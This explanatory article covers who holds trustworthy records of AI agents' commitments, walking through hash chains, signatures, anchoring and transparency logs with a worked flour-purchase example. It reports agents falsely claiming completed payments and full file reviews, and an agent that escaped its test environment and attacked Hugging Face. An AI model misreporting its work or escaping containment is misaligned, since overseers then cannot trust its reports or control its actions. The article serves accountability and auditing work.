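# Who holds the authoritative record when AI agents make commitments

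## What records does an AI agent's commitment leave?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering or paying for goods, on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. A commitment is a prediction, promise or executed action to which people may later hold the agent or its principal, such as a forecast, an agreement to terms or a payment. Commitments leave records on several organisations' computers. Most of those organisations have a stake in the outcome, so a dispute over a commitment easily becomes one over whose record to believe.

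AI agents already make deals of this sort. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which the AI company's Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees, without human intervention once bargaining began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. Anthropic ran the agents on both sides of every deal and could read all their messages, which nobody can do when the agents belong to different firms. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

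### A purchase of flour

For example, a bakery's agent forecasts on Monday that the bakery will need 400 kg of flour for the following week. It looks for sellers on an online marketplace, where a mill's agent promises 400 kg by Friday at €0.80 per kg. The bakery's agent accepts and pays €320 through the marketplace, which uses an outside payment service to move the money.

The bakery rents its agent from a software firm. That firm is the agent's operator, meaning the organisation that runs it. The mill runs its own agent, so it is principal and operator at once. From the bakery's side the mill is the counterparty, and the marketplace and the payment service are platforms, intermediaries that keep records of their own. Five organisations end up holding something:

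| Step | Bakery | Operator of the bakery's agent | Mill | Marketplace | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 400 kg | The figure the agent reported | A log of the sales data that went in and the forecast that came out | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Promise: 400 kg by Friday at €0.80 per kg | A copy of the offer, if the agent passed it on | The message as it arrived | The message as it left, and the mill's own agent log | The message and the order | Nothing |
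| Payment: €320 | The agent's report and a bank statement | The payment request and the response to it | A payout notice | The status of the order | A ledger entry |

Each of the five is a record-holder, meaning that it stores a record and could alter, delete or withhold it. The records are spread very unevenly. If the forecast turns out badly wrong and the bakery wants its subscription fee back, the firm it is complaining about holds the only detailed evidence. All five have some record of the payment, however, so an operator that rewrote its own log would still have to explain why it didn't match the payment service's ledger.

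### Predictions, promises and executed actions

What the bakery would have to prove depends on the kind of commitment. For a prediction, it must prove what the agent said and when, but not that the agent had permission to forecast. Suppose the bakery ends the week with 150 kg of flour it cannot use, and the operator produces a log with a forecast of 250 kg in it. The bakery needs to show which figure the agent gave, and that the agent gave it before anyone knew the week's sales, because a forecast written afterwards is worthless however accurate it is.

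Proving a promise requires showing both what was promised and that the agent had authority to promise it. The mill may concede that its agent offered flour at €0.80 but object that the agent wasn't authorized to go below €0.95. Timing can also matter, for example if the offer had lapsed, but the typical dispute is over what the terms were and whether they bind the mill. A mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, is meant to settle the buyer's side of that question in advance.

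An agent's own report is poor proof that an action happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and then reported a dialog reading "Payment has been completed", which the browser had not returned. After another click the browser was still on the payment page, but the agent claimed to see the details of a confirmed reservation and created calendar events from them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failed delegation, counted 679 reports of agents misstating what they had done, 10.3% of the total. The bakery should therefore check the payment service's ledger for the €320 before it looks at its agent's message.

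The kinds can overlap in one event. When the mill's agent sends its offer, the sending is an executed action and the offer is a promise. Proof that the message was sent does not establish whether the agent had authority to make the offer.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every scheme for keeping such records relies on two tools from cryptography. The first, a hash, is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a public recipe, that changes if the data change. A common recipe, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but there is no publicly known practical way to construct two texts with the same fingerprint. If the bakery keeps the hash of the mill's offer and the mill later produces a version with €0.90 in it, the fingerprints will not match.

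The catch is that the mill can compute a fresh hash for the altered offer just as easily. A hash exposes a change only to someone who has the original hash from a place that the person making the change could not reach. (A hash chain, in which every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, extends the idea to a whole log and has the same catch.)

A digital signature ties the data to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer makes a code with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. RSA, an older signature scheme, can be demonstrated with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose the mill's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its secret key is 7, and the hash of the offer, shortened to one digit for this example, is 4. The mill raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16,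 as the signature. The bakery raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the price and the hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. Anyone can work out the secret key in this example, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11 and the key can be calculated from those factors. A real 4,096-bit key replaces 33 with a number of more than 1,200 digits.

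Since the signature covers the hash, a forger without the secret key has to break either the signature scheme or the hash function. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) shows that the probability of a false record passing the check is at most ε_sig + ε_hash, where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two texts with the same hash. Both are practically zero for sound schemes, but a thief who has copied the secret key can sign a false record without breaking either one.

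Cryptographic schemes can also become less secure over time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body, and both companies plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. Loss of security over time matters more for a supply contract that someone may litigate in eight years than for an order of 400 kg of flour.

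*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) splits non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having made a statement or taken an action, into two levels. Key-holder non-repudiation is proof that whoever held the key made the signature, and existing tools can provide it. Intent non-repudiation would be proof that a human understood and intended the specific result. For example, a baker who told her agent to keep the shop stocked with flour did not choose the mill, week and price of a particular order. Even a perfect signature does not prove intent, and how to prove it is an open problem that more cryptography will not solve.

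### Six tests for a record

The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* lists four characteristics of a trustworthy record from ISO 15489, the international standard for records management: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. For agents' commitments, it helps to divide these into five tests: authorship, unaltered content, time and order, completeness, and availability. It also helps to add a sixth that the standard leaves out, the independence of the record-holder.

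Tracing a commitment to the party behind it requires at least two links. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on a scheme for agent identity in China, distinguishes the link between an action and an agent from the link between that agent and its principal. A signed offer gives the bakery evidence that a particular agent made it, but the bakery needs another credential to connect the agent to the mill. Whether the agent had authority to sell at €0.80 is a separate question.

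Hashes and signatures show that a record's content has not been altered, but they do much less to show when it was written. A date the author entered is only the author's claim, and the author's signature does not make it more reliable. The order of events can matter even when the exact hour does not, such as whether the bakery accepted before or after the mill withdrew.

Completeness means that no relevant record is missing. ISO 15489 puts it under integrity, together with freedom from alteration, but in practice cryptography is good at detecting alterations and poor at detecting omissions. The operator could hand over ten genuine messages and leave out the eleventh, in which the mill warned that the Friday date might slip. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises the same problem with public logs of agents' actions. If a log returns only ten of twenty entries, each of the ten still passes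 every cryptographic check.

A record must also be available to the person who needs it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline relied on terms in its tariff but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal held that it had not proven a contractual defence.

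Figuera adds independence to the requirements in ISO 15489. He wants each record to come from a party that was present at the action and is structurally separate from the agent. ISO 15489 treats records as something that an organisation or person keeps in the course of its own business, so it has no particular reason to address whether the keeper is also the party under suspicion. That question is hard to avoid with agents. Figuera points out that commercial tools for observing agents collect their traces from inside the agent's process or from its operator's infrastructure, so a compromised agent can omit or invent entries and an operator can rewrite them. Independence comes in degrees, though. The payment service has little reason to lie about the €320, while the marketplace has somewhat more if it earns a commission on completed orders.

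### What agent non-repudiation covers

Keita and Homan give the property a formal definition for agents. Fix a rule D that picks out which actions somebody must account for, such as messages and payments. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if, for every executed action x with D(x) = 1, the record contains an entry that binds together

- the identity of the agent that performed x,
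- the content of x, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time,
- the position of x in the order of the session,

in such a way that afterwards no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

They add a condition on completeness, which holds "by construction" when the software cannot let a designated action take effect before its entry exists. Instructing the agent to log its own actions does not meet this condition, because a bug or a dishonest operator could let an action take effect without an entry. In the flour deal, the software would have to hold back the €320 until it had saved the entry for the payment.

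Under the six tests, the definition ensures that records are unaltered and in order. It also ensures that a record can be traced to the agent that made it, but doesn't establish which principal the agent acts for or whether it has authority to agree a price. A forecast could be in its proper place in the sequence without any proof of the day the agent made it, because the definition covers order but not clock time. It requires complete records only of what D covers. If D covers only payments, the system can leave both the forecast and the acceptance unlogged and still satisfy the definition.

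It does not cover availability or independence. If an operator refuses to hand over the log, the verifier has nothing to check. In Keita and Homan's own software, an outside service holds the signing key and receives only hashes, which provides some independence, but they deliberately leave the choice of mechanism open.

### Authentic, true and authoritative

A record can pass all six tests and still be false. Content, as defined above, is what the system observed at the time, so if the payment service wrongly returned "paid", the log will accurately preserve that error.

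The distinction is an old one in diplomatics, the study of the form and origin of documents, which grew out of efforts to detect forged charters. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, separates legal authenticity (a public authority vouches for the document), diplomatic authenticity (the document follows the practice of its time and place, and the person with authority to sign it did so) and historical authenticity (what it reports is true), and treats them as wholly independent. A certificate that an office issues through the proper procedure but with wrong information is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. Medieval owners whose charters had burned sometimes forged replacements with the same information, so the documents were counterfeit but their contents were true. In the flour deal, a record is authentic if it comes from its stated author and time, and true if it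 matches what happened.

AI agents produce many records that are authentic but false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each agent's final report with the transcript of its actions. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the reader by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. These rates may not carry over from file review to purchasing. But a signature on any of the misleading reports would have been valid, even though the transcript contradicted the report.

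An "authoritative" record is a third thing, and the term has two meanings. In ISO 15489, as the Digital Curation Centre summarises it, an authoritative record is authentic, reliable, intact and usable. In a dispute, the term has the narrower meaning of the record that the parties or a tribunal agree will settle the matter. Project Deal illustrates the difference. Anthropic ran four copies of its market at once, and the same broken bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 in one copy and $38 in another. The messages were equally genuine in all four, but only the copy the company had designated counted for the exchange of goods. Employees did not learn which copy that was until they had finished a survey on the results.

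In the airline case, no one had designated an authoritative record. The chatbot's answer and the airline's web page were both authentic but contradicted each other, and the page stated the policy correctly. The Civil Resolution Tribunal still found that the passenger had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and it awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation. It did not treat the chatbot's answer as a term of the contract. The screenshot mattered because it established what the airline had told the passenger, even though the answer was wrong.

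Parties can also agree beforehand which record will be authoritative. According to Duranti, a document in the ancient world was authentic because it was kept in a designated temple, treasury or public office, so people began to bring forgeries to these places. If the bakery and the mill accept terms that make the marketplace's order page final, they have an authoritative record from the first day, but either of them can win a dispute by getting a false entry onto that page.

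## Can an operator prove what its own agent did?

Usually the only detailed account of an agent's work is a log that the agent or its operator writes. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their log in a simple JSON text file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. Operating systems protect their logs better, for example by letting programs add to a log file but not change existing entries. In the flour deal, the software firm that runs the bakery's agent may be honest about the forecast, but it can't show that with a file it could have edited.

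Logs also lose information by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. The entries that survive can also be too incomplete to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Similarly, an entry reading "payment requested", with no amount or payee, would do little to help the bakery.

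### A hash chain for the flour deal

Each entry in a hash chain includes the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on everything earlier in the log. Replacing SHA-256 with a much weaker function makes the arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. In this example, an entry's hash is the remainder after adding its figure to the previous entry's hash, squaring the sum and dividing by 79. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous hash.

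| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Sum | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast: 400 kg | 0 | 400 | 25 |
| 2 | Offer accepted: 80 cents per kg | 25 | 105 | 44 |
| 3 | Payment: €320 | 44 | 364 | 13 |

Suppose the forecast turns out too high and someone at the software firm changes the first entry from 400 kg to 250 kg. Anyone who checks the log recalculates the first hash and gets 11, the remainder when 250 squared (62,500) is divided by 79. The second entry still contains the original hash, 25, so the check fails there.

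The firm can update the later entries too, though. It puts 11 into the second entry, whose hash becomes 65, and then puts 65 into the third, whose hash becomes 21. The whole false log now passes the check. A computer can do the same to thousands of entries in about a second. Signatures don't prevent this either, because the firm holds the key and can sign the new version.

An outsider who knows that the last hash used to be 13 could expose the change. If the bakery received that number on the day of the payment, it can show that a log ending in 21 is a different log. Without an earlier hash held outside the firm, the chain proves only that the log is consistent with itself.

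### Truncated, missing and backdated entries

Besides rewriting entries, an operator can delete the third one, which leaves a valid two-entry chain ending in 44. Each entry refers only to the one before it, so nothing in the remaining log shows that there was a payment. Sahu (2026) proposes a log format of this kind in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* and acknowledges that detecting such a deletion requires information from outside the log.

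Omitted actions are a harder problem, because an action that was never logged leaves no entry to hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography on the operator's own entries cannot solve it. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent made only authorized payments. In the other, it made the same payments plus an unauthorized one, which the operator left out of the log. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both. The verdict "every payment was authorized" would be wrong in the second history, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

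An operator's claim that its agent made only authorized payments is much easier to refute than to support. One payment in the payment service's ledger that no authorization covers refutes it, as long as the list of authorizations is complete. To support the claim, the operator needs a record that it doesn't write and that would show any unauthorized payment. Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and the firm's mail gateway shows four. The log passes every check, so the discrepancy appears only when it is compared with the gateway's record. Even then, the comparison doesn't establish who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account.

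Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Finally, the firm could write the whole log on the day the bakery complains. It could give each entry a plausible time on the right day and compute the hashes in order, and the chain would be as valid as a genuine one.

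### Sequence numbers, early entries and separate keys

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to reveal missing entries. If the bakery receives entries 1 and 3, it knows to ask for 2. But an operator that rewrites its log can also renumber it, and deleting the last entry leaves no gap. The numbers become useful once an outsider knows how many entries there should be. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package whose developer, Brian Kuan, proposes that a witness outside the operator's control periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. Other parties would have little reason to trust a witness that the operator runs.

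Another remedy is to write an entry before the action. The agent's software would log that it is about to pay €320, then pay, then log the result. If it crashes halfway, an unfinished entry remains. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another proposal for a log format, gives a further reason to log first: a log written afterwards can't prove that a policy check took place before the agent acted. Keita and Homan's condition is stricter because it blocks the action until the entry exists.

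The bakery again has only the operator's word that the entry came before the action. Each entry in Sharif's format has a field stating whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A false value breaks the format's rules, but the hash chain cannot show that the value is false. To check the timing, the bakery would need to have received the entry's hash before the money moved.

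A separate process can also hold the signing key. For example, the agent requests a payment, and a gateway makes the payment and signs the log entry. An agent that malfunctions or is hijacked by malicious instructions then can't forge or delete its own history. Hood (2026) proposes the same separation for a log of agents' actions, where the platform running the log signs the statements about an agent.

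How much this helps depends on who runs the gateway. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is plausible if another organisation runs the recorder, but much less so if the software firm runs both the recorder and the agent. The separate key would then protect the bakery from a faulty agent but not from the firm.

### Anchoring and the Agent Flight Recorder

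Anchoring means giving the latest hash to an outsider. If the software firm sends the bakery the number 13 right after the payment, the firm can no longer change or remove any of the three entries, or insert new ones among them, without detection. The bakery also knows that the entries existed by then. With a real hash, the outsider doesn't need to see the entries, so the firm can anchor a log that contains other customers' business. The firm can still rewrite anything it has written since the last anchor.

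The most detailed test of these layers comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder stores eight things about each action:

- the action the agent proposed,
- the policy checks on it,
- any human approval,
- the command the software actually ran,
- the effects,
- the sources the agent had consulted,
- the versions of the code,
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

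The recorder links these events in a hash chain and also groups them into batches, each under a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top hash fixes every entry beneath it. It then chains the batches together. If Mₜ is the top hash of batch t, the recorder computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. An operator that drops a whole batch breaks the link to the next one. The recorder posts only Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, and a pointer to its predecessor on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that neither side of a dispute controls.

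The researchers built five versions to find out what each layer contributes. They started with plain text logging, then added a structured format, the hash chain, Merkle batches of 100 events and anchoring, one at a time. They then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering detected | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
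|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second valid version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, which has no successor to expose them. The bottom row matters most to the bakery. The edits and deletions in this test left the other hashes unchanged, as a careless tamperer would. An operator that recomputes the chain produces a second valid version, which only anchoring caught. The percentages come from ten positions in a simulated log, so they confirm how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how often it would defeat real attackers.

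The full system takes a median of 48 microseconds to log an event, compared with 20 for plain text, and uses 512 bytes of storage per event instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring by measuring the computing charge on a test network and applying assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next anchor. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. A separate anchor for the flour deal would cost about a quarter of a cent on that network.

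A blockchain isn't essential. In a dispute between the bakery and its software firm, the bakery's own inbox would be enough if the bakery could prove when the hash arrived. The researchers accept that a cheaper service may be better if the parties have agreed on it in advance, but they did not test one.

Their system is not designed to guarantee a complete record. If an action bypasses the recorder, no hash of it exists, and the chain of batches can't reveal that one event is missing from a batch. They suggest running the payment gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is executing, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. An operator can also delay anchoring, so somebody has to watch for that. Anchoring doesn't preserve the entries themselves, so if the firm loses them or refuses to hand them over, the bakery can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

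### A log on the owner's own machine

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people who run agents on their own hardware are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents do. PunkGo, which implements this idea, runs on the owner's computer and gives the owner the log. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, which checks that the agent has permission before recording an action. Only this program may write to the log. PunkGo uses a Merkle tree in place of a hash chain, which allows short proofs that a particular entry is in the log. For a log of 10,000 entries, a proof is 448 bytes.

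The Flight Recorder is meant to convince outsiders who distrust the operator, while PunkGo protects owners from their own agents. In one test, Zhang bypassed the trusted program and changed the third of five stored events, which then no longer matched the tree. But an owner with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the data and build a new tree. Zhang explicitly excludes this attack and suggests protected hardware and outside anchoring as later additions. If the bakery ran its agent this way, it would no longer depend on the software firm for the forecast, but in a dispute with the mill it would be the operator and could edit its own log.

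PunkGo's log is also "complete" only in a narrow sense. In another test Zhang submitted 20 actions, and the five that exceeded the agent's permissions left no entry. This was deliberate, but it means the owner can't see later that the agent attempted them. PunkGo doesn't confine agents, so they can take actions without submitting them, and those actions aren't logged. When a command runs outside PunkGo, PunkGo accepts the result the agent submits without checking it, although such reports can be wrong.

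### Two proposals for a common format

If every operator invents its own format, an auditor has to learn each one. Several people have therefore submitted Internet-Drafts on agent audit trails to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months. The August 2026 drafts by Sahu and Sharif are individual proposals, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard. An IETF working group has taken up a related draft on agents' identity, which Zhao reports requires tamper-evident audit records, but that draft is also unfinished.

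Sahu proposes the smaller format. The component that controls the agent's actions must sign every entry, and anyone with the log and the public key can check the signatures without a network connection. Sahu requires no outside service so that the format can work on isolated systems. As a result, someone checking the log can't tell whether it has been truncated. To fix this, Sahu suggests a signed statement of the log's identity, number of entries and latest hash, which an outsider could countersign, but defers this to a future version of the draft.

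Sharif's draft covers more but makes more of it optional. An agent at the lower trust levels may write its own log, which Sharif acknowledges is weaker evidence, and signatures are optional. At higher levels, the draft recommends an independent recorder and timestamps from an outside authority. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before every payment. The original March version had none of these provisions, so an operator could have complied with it by writing every entry after the event.

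Sharif also recommends ending each session's log with an entry that gives the number of records and a hash covering the session. If that entry is missing, someone may have cut the log short, but the session may also have crashed, so an operator could remove the last few entries and blame a crash. Sharif advises storing the closing hash in a separate system, which amounts to anchoring.

To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and Sahu advises against them, so an entry would typically contain a hash of the forecast and not the figure of 400 kg. The bakery could check the message it received against this hash, but only if it had kept an exact copy. Otherwise it would depend on the firm to produce the original. Sharif's format also lets an operator erase an entry that contains personal data. The operator leaves a marker showing the erasure and the stated reason, and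 keeps the old hash so that the chain still works. A flour forecast contains no personal data, so erasing one on those grounds would look odd.

Neither draft requires the operator to give a hash to an outsider, so an operator could comply with either and still rewrite its log. The drafts can still be changed before the law requires such logs. According to Zhao, an amendment in July postponed the AI Act's logging duty to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Sharif gives the earlier start date of August 2026.

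### Reconstructing thousands of actions

Even a log that nobody has altered may be too long for a person to read. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used AI agents to analyse them and reported that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial AI models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

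Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, identifies the intruder as an agent that had escaped from its test environment during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agent's logs, from an outside server the agent had taken over, and matched them with its own platform logs. It recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions had led nowhere, according to the excerpts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and the company found reconstruction by hand impractical. Help Net Security calculated that reading one action a minute would take twelve days without a break.

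Hugging Face was the victim and had to work with the evidence it could find. An operator with its own complete log would have an easier task but would still have to turn thousands of entries into an account that someone else could check. If AI writes that account, each claim needs a reference to the log entries that support it, because the analysis can contain mistakes.

Structured logs are easier to search than plain text. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the policy check associated with it. A keyword search of the plain text returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned just the relevant entry. They chose both the failure and the queries, so results in a real investigation would probably be less clear-cut. Still, an operator could give the bakery a year of genuine but unstructured entries that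 barely help it find Monday's forecast.

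## What does an independent append-only log add?

Anchoring leaves the entries with the operator and gives an outsider only their latest hash. With a transparency log, an outside organisation keeps the log itself and accepts entries from many parties. Anyone can request a short proof that the organisation hasn't altered or removed entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which web browsers use to police the companies that vouch for websites.

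### Certificate Transparency

A browser that opens a bank's website checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities (CAs) sign these statements. Browsers trust many CAs, so one bad CA can vouch for an impostor of any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces Certificate Transparency to that break-in.

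Before Certificate Transparency, the owner of a website usually had no way to learn that a certificate authority (CA) had issued a certificate in its name. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the owner can look for them. It doesn't stop a CA from issuing a bad certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the pressure on CAs is supposed to come from browsers. If browsers refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, CAs have to log everything they issue.

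A submitter, here the CA, sends an entry to the log and gets back a signed receipt. A monitor reads the entries to find ones that shouldn't be there. A witness checks that no earlier entry has been changed or removed since its last visit and countersigns the log's current state, which it can do without reading the entries. In the flour deal, the software firm would submit the forecast to a log run by an unrelated company. The bakery would be the natural monitor, and a university could be a witness.

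The receipt in Certificate Transparency is only a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) uses a formal model to test whether, once a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who checks later will find it in the log. This holds only if the log is honest and the deadline for adding entries has passed. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, users of newer transparency logs check a proof that the entry is there. A bakery would also want that proof before paying €320 based on a logged offer.

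### Finding one entry among a million

Suppose the log holds eight entries, and the third is the forecast of 400 kg. The toy hash function from the flour chain turns 400 into 25. Building a Merkle tree also requires a rule for joining two neighbouring hashes. The rule here is to double the left hash, add the right one, square the sum and keep the remainder after dividing by 79.

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
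|---|---|
| Top hash | 76 |
| Groups of four entries | 31, 64 |
| Pairs of entries | 45, 19, 72, 22 |
| Single entries | 5, 50, 25, 13, 8, 9, 20, 1 |

The log signs the top hash together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint. To prove that the forecast is in the log, it sends the bakery just three hashes: 13, 45 and 64. The bakery starts from its own copy of the forecast and works upwards:

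1. It joins 25 and 13. Twice 25 plus 13 is 63, and 63 squared leaves a remainder of 19.
2. It joins 45 and 19. The sum is 109, which gives 31.
3. It joins 31 and 64. The sum is 126, which gives 76, the hash in the checkpoint.

This is an inclusion proof. If the software firm claims that the third entry was 250 kg, the same calculation starts from 11, passes through 40 and 73, and ends at 18. The bakery never sees the other seven entries.

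Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. For a log of a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, because 2 to the power 20 is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes.

A consistency proof compares two states of the log. Suppose the bakery first checked the log when it had four entries and a top hash of 31. It now sees eight entries and a top hash of 76. The log sends it a single hash, 64. Joining 31 and 64 gives 76, so the four old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

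The proof takes a little more work when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree. With six entries, the top hash was 23, the result of joining 31 and 72. The log now sends 31, 72 and 22. The bakery joins the first two to get the old top hash, 23. It then joins 72 and 22 to get 64, and 31 and 64 to get the new top hash, 76. With a real hash function, a log that had altered an old entry couldn't supply hashes that reproduce both top hashes.

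An honest log can always supply these proofs. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the standard, points out that if a log signed a receipt and later cannot prove that the entry is there, this is evidence that the log is malfunctioning.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log company can pass both tests by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose the company is helping the software firm. It shows the bakery the tree with the 400 kg entry, whose top hash is 76. It shows an arbitrator a tree that differs only in the third entry, which reads 250 kg, so its top hash is 18. The bakery gets a valid inclusion proof for 400 kg, and the arbitrator gets one for 250 kg. Consistency proofs don't reveal this, because each version only adds new entries to its own earlier ones.

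This is a split view, and the bakery and the arbitrator will discover it as soon as they compare checkpoints. Their checkpoints both carry the log's signature and cover eight entries, but have different top hashes, which an honestly run log cannot produce. However, they may not compare them until long after the deal, if at all.

Witnesses perform the comparison routinely. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness countersigns a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the checkpoints the witness signed before. A witness that has signed for the tree ending in 76 will refuse the one ending in 18. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require countersignatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

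If the bakery and the arbitrator each accept a quorum of one signature from three witnesses, the log's operator can show each version to a different witness. If both require two of the three, at least one witness must have signed both versions, so the operator can get both accepted only if a witness is corrupt or broken.

*The Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes such a log for every agent, with a new checkpoint every five minutes. Witnesses publish their countersignatures where the log's operator cannot write. More than 600 agents already use one implementation. Reviewers found faults in it, including one concerning a witness's first visit. The witness then has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so it can confirm only that the log signed the current one. An operator could create this situation by rewriting a log and giving it a new name. Under the draft, a first countersignature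 therefore no longer counts as proof that a witness has checked the log's history.

In other cases, the checking software took the public key from the file it was checking, so a forger could invent a key, sign a false history with it and supply both. Another error allowed forged inclusion and consistency proofs in trees of more than about 4.3 billion entries. The Merkle construction was sound in all these cases, but the bakery would have been relying on the faulty software.

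### Backdating, a broken log and a neglected one

Certificate Transparency has had enough failures to show where the model is strong. Its clearest success involved WoSign, a Chinese CA. Browsers had announced that they would reject certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and had a start date in 2016 or later. But a CA sets the start date itself, so it could backdate a certificate. *WoSign and StartCom*, published by Firefox maker Mozilla, identifies 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign normally issued this type during Chinese office hours, with a visible gap for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread over the whole day and night.

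Six of the certificates also contained receipts from public logs, dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates' supposed start dates. A CA has to obtain such a receipt before it can sign the certificate that contains it. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one certificate with a start date of 20 December and a receipt from 18 January, so WoSign cannot have signed it before 18 January. Among the 898 certificates of this kind that WoSign had ever issued, no others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

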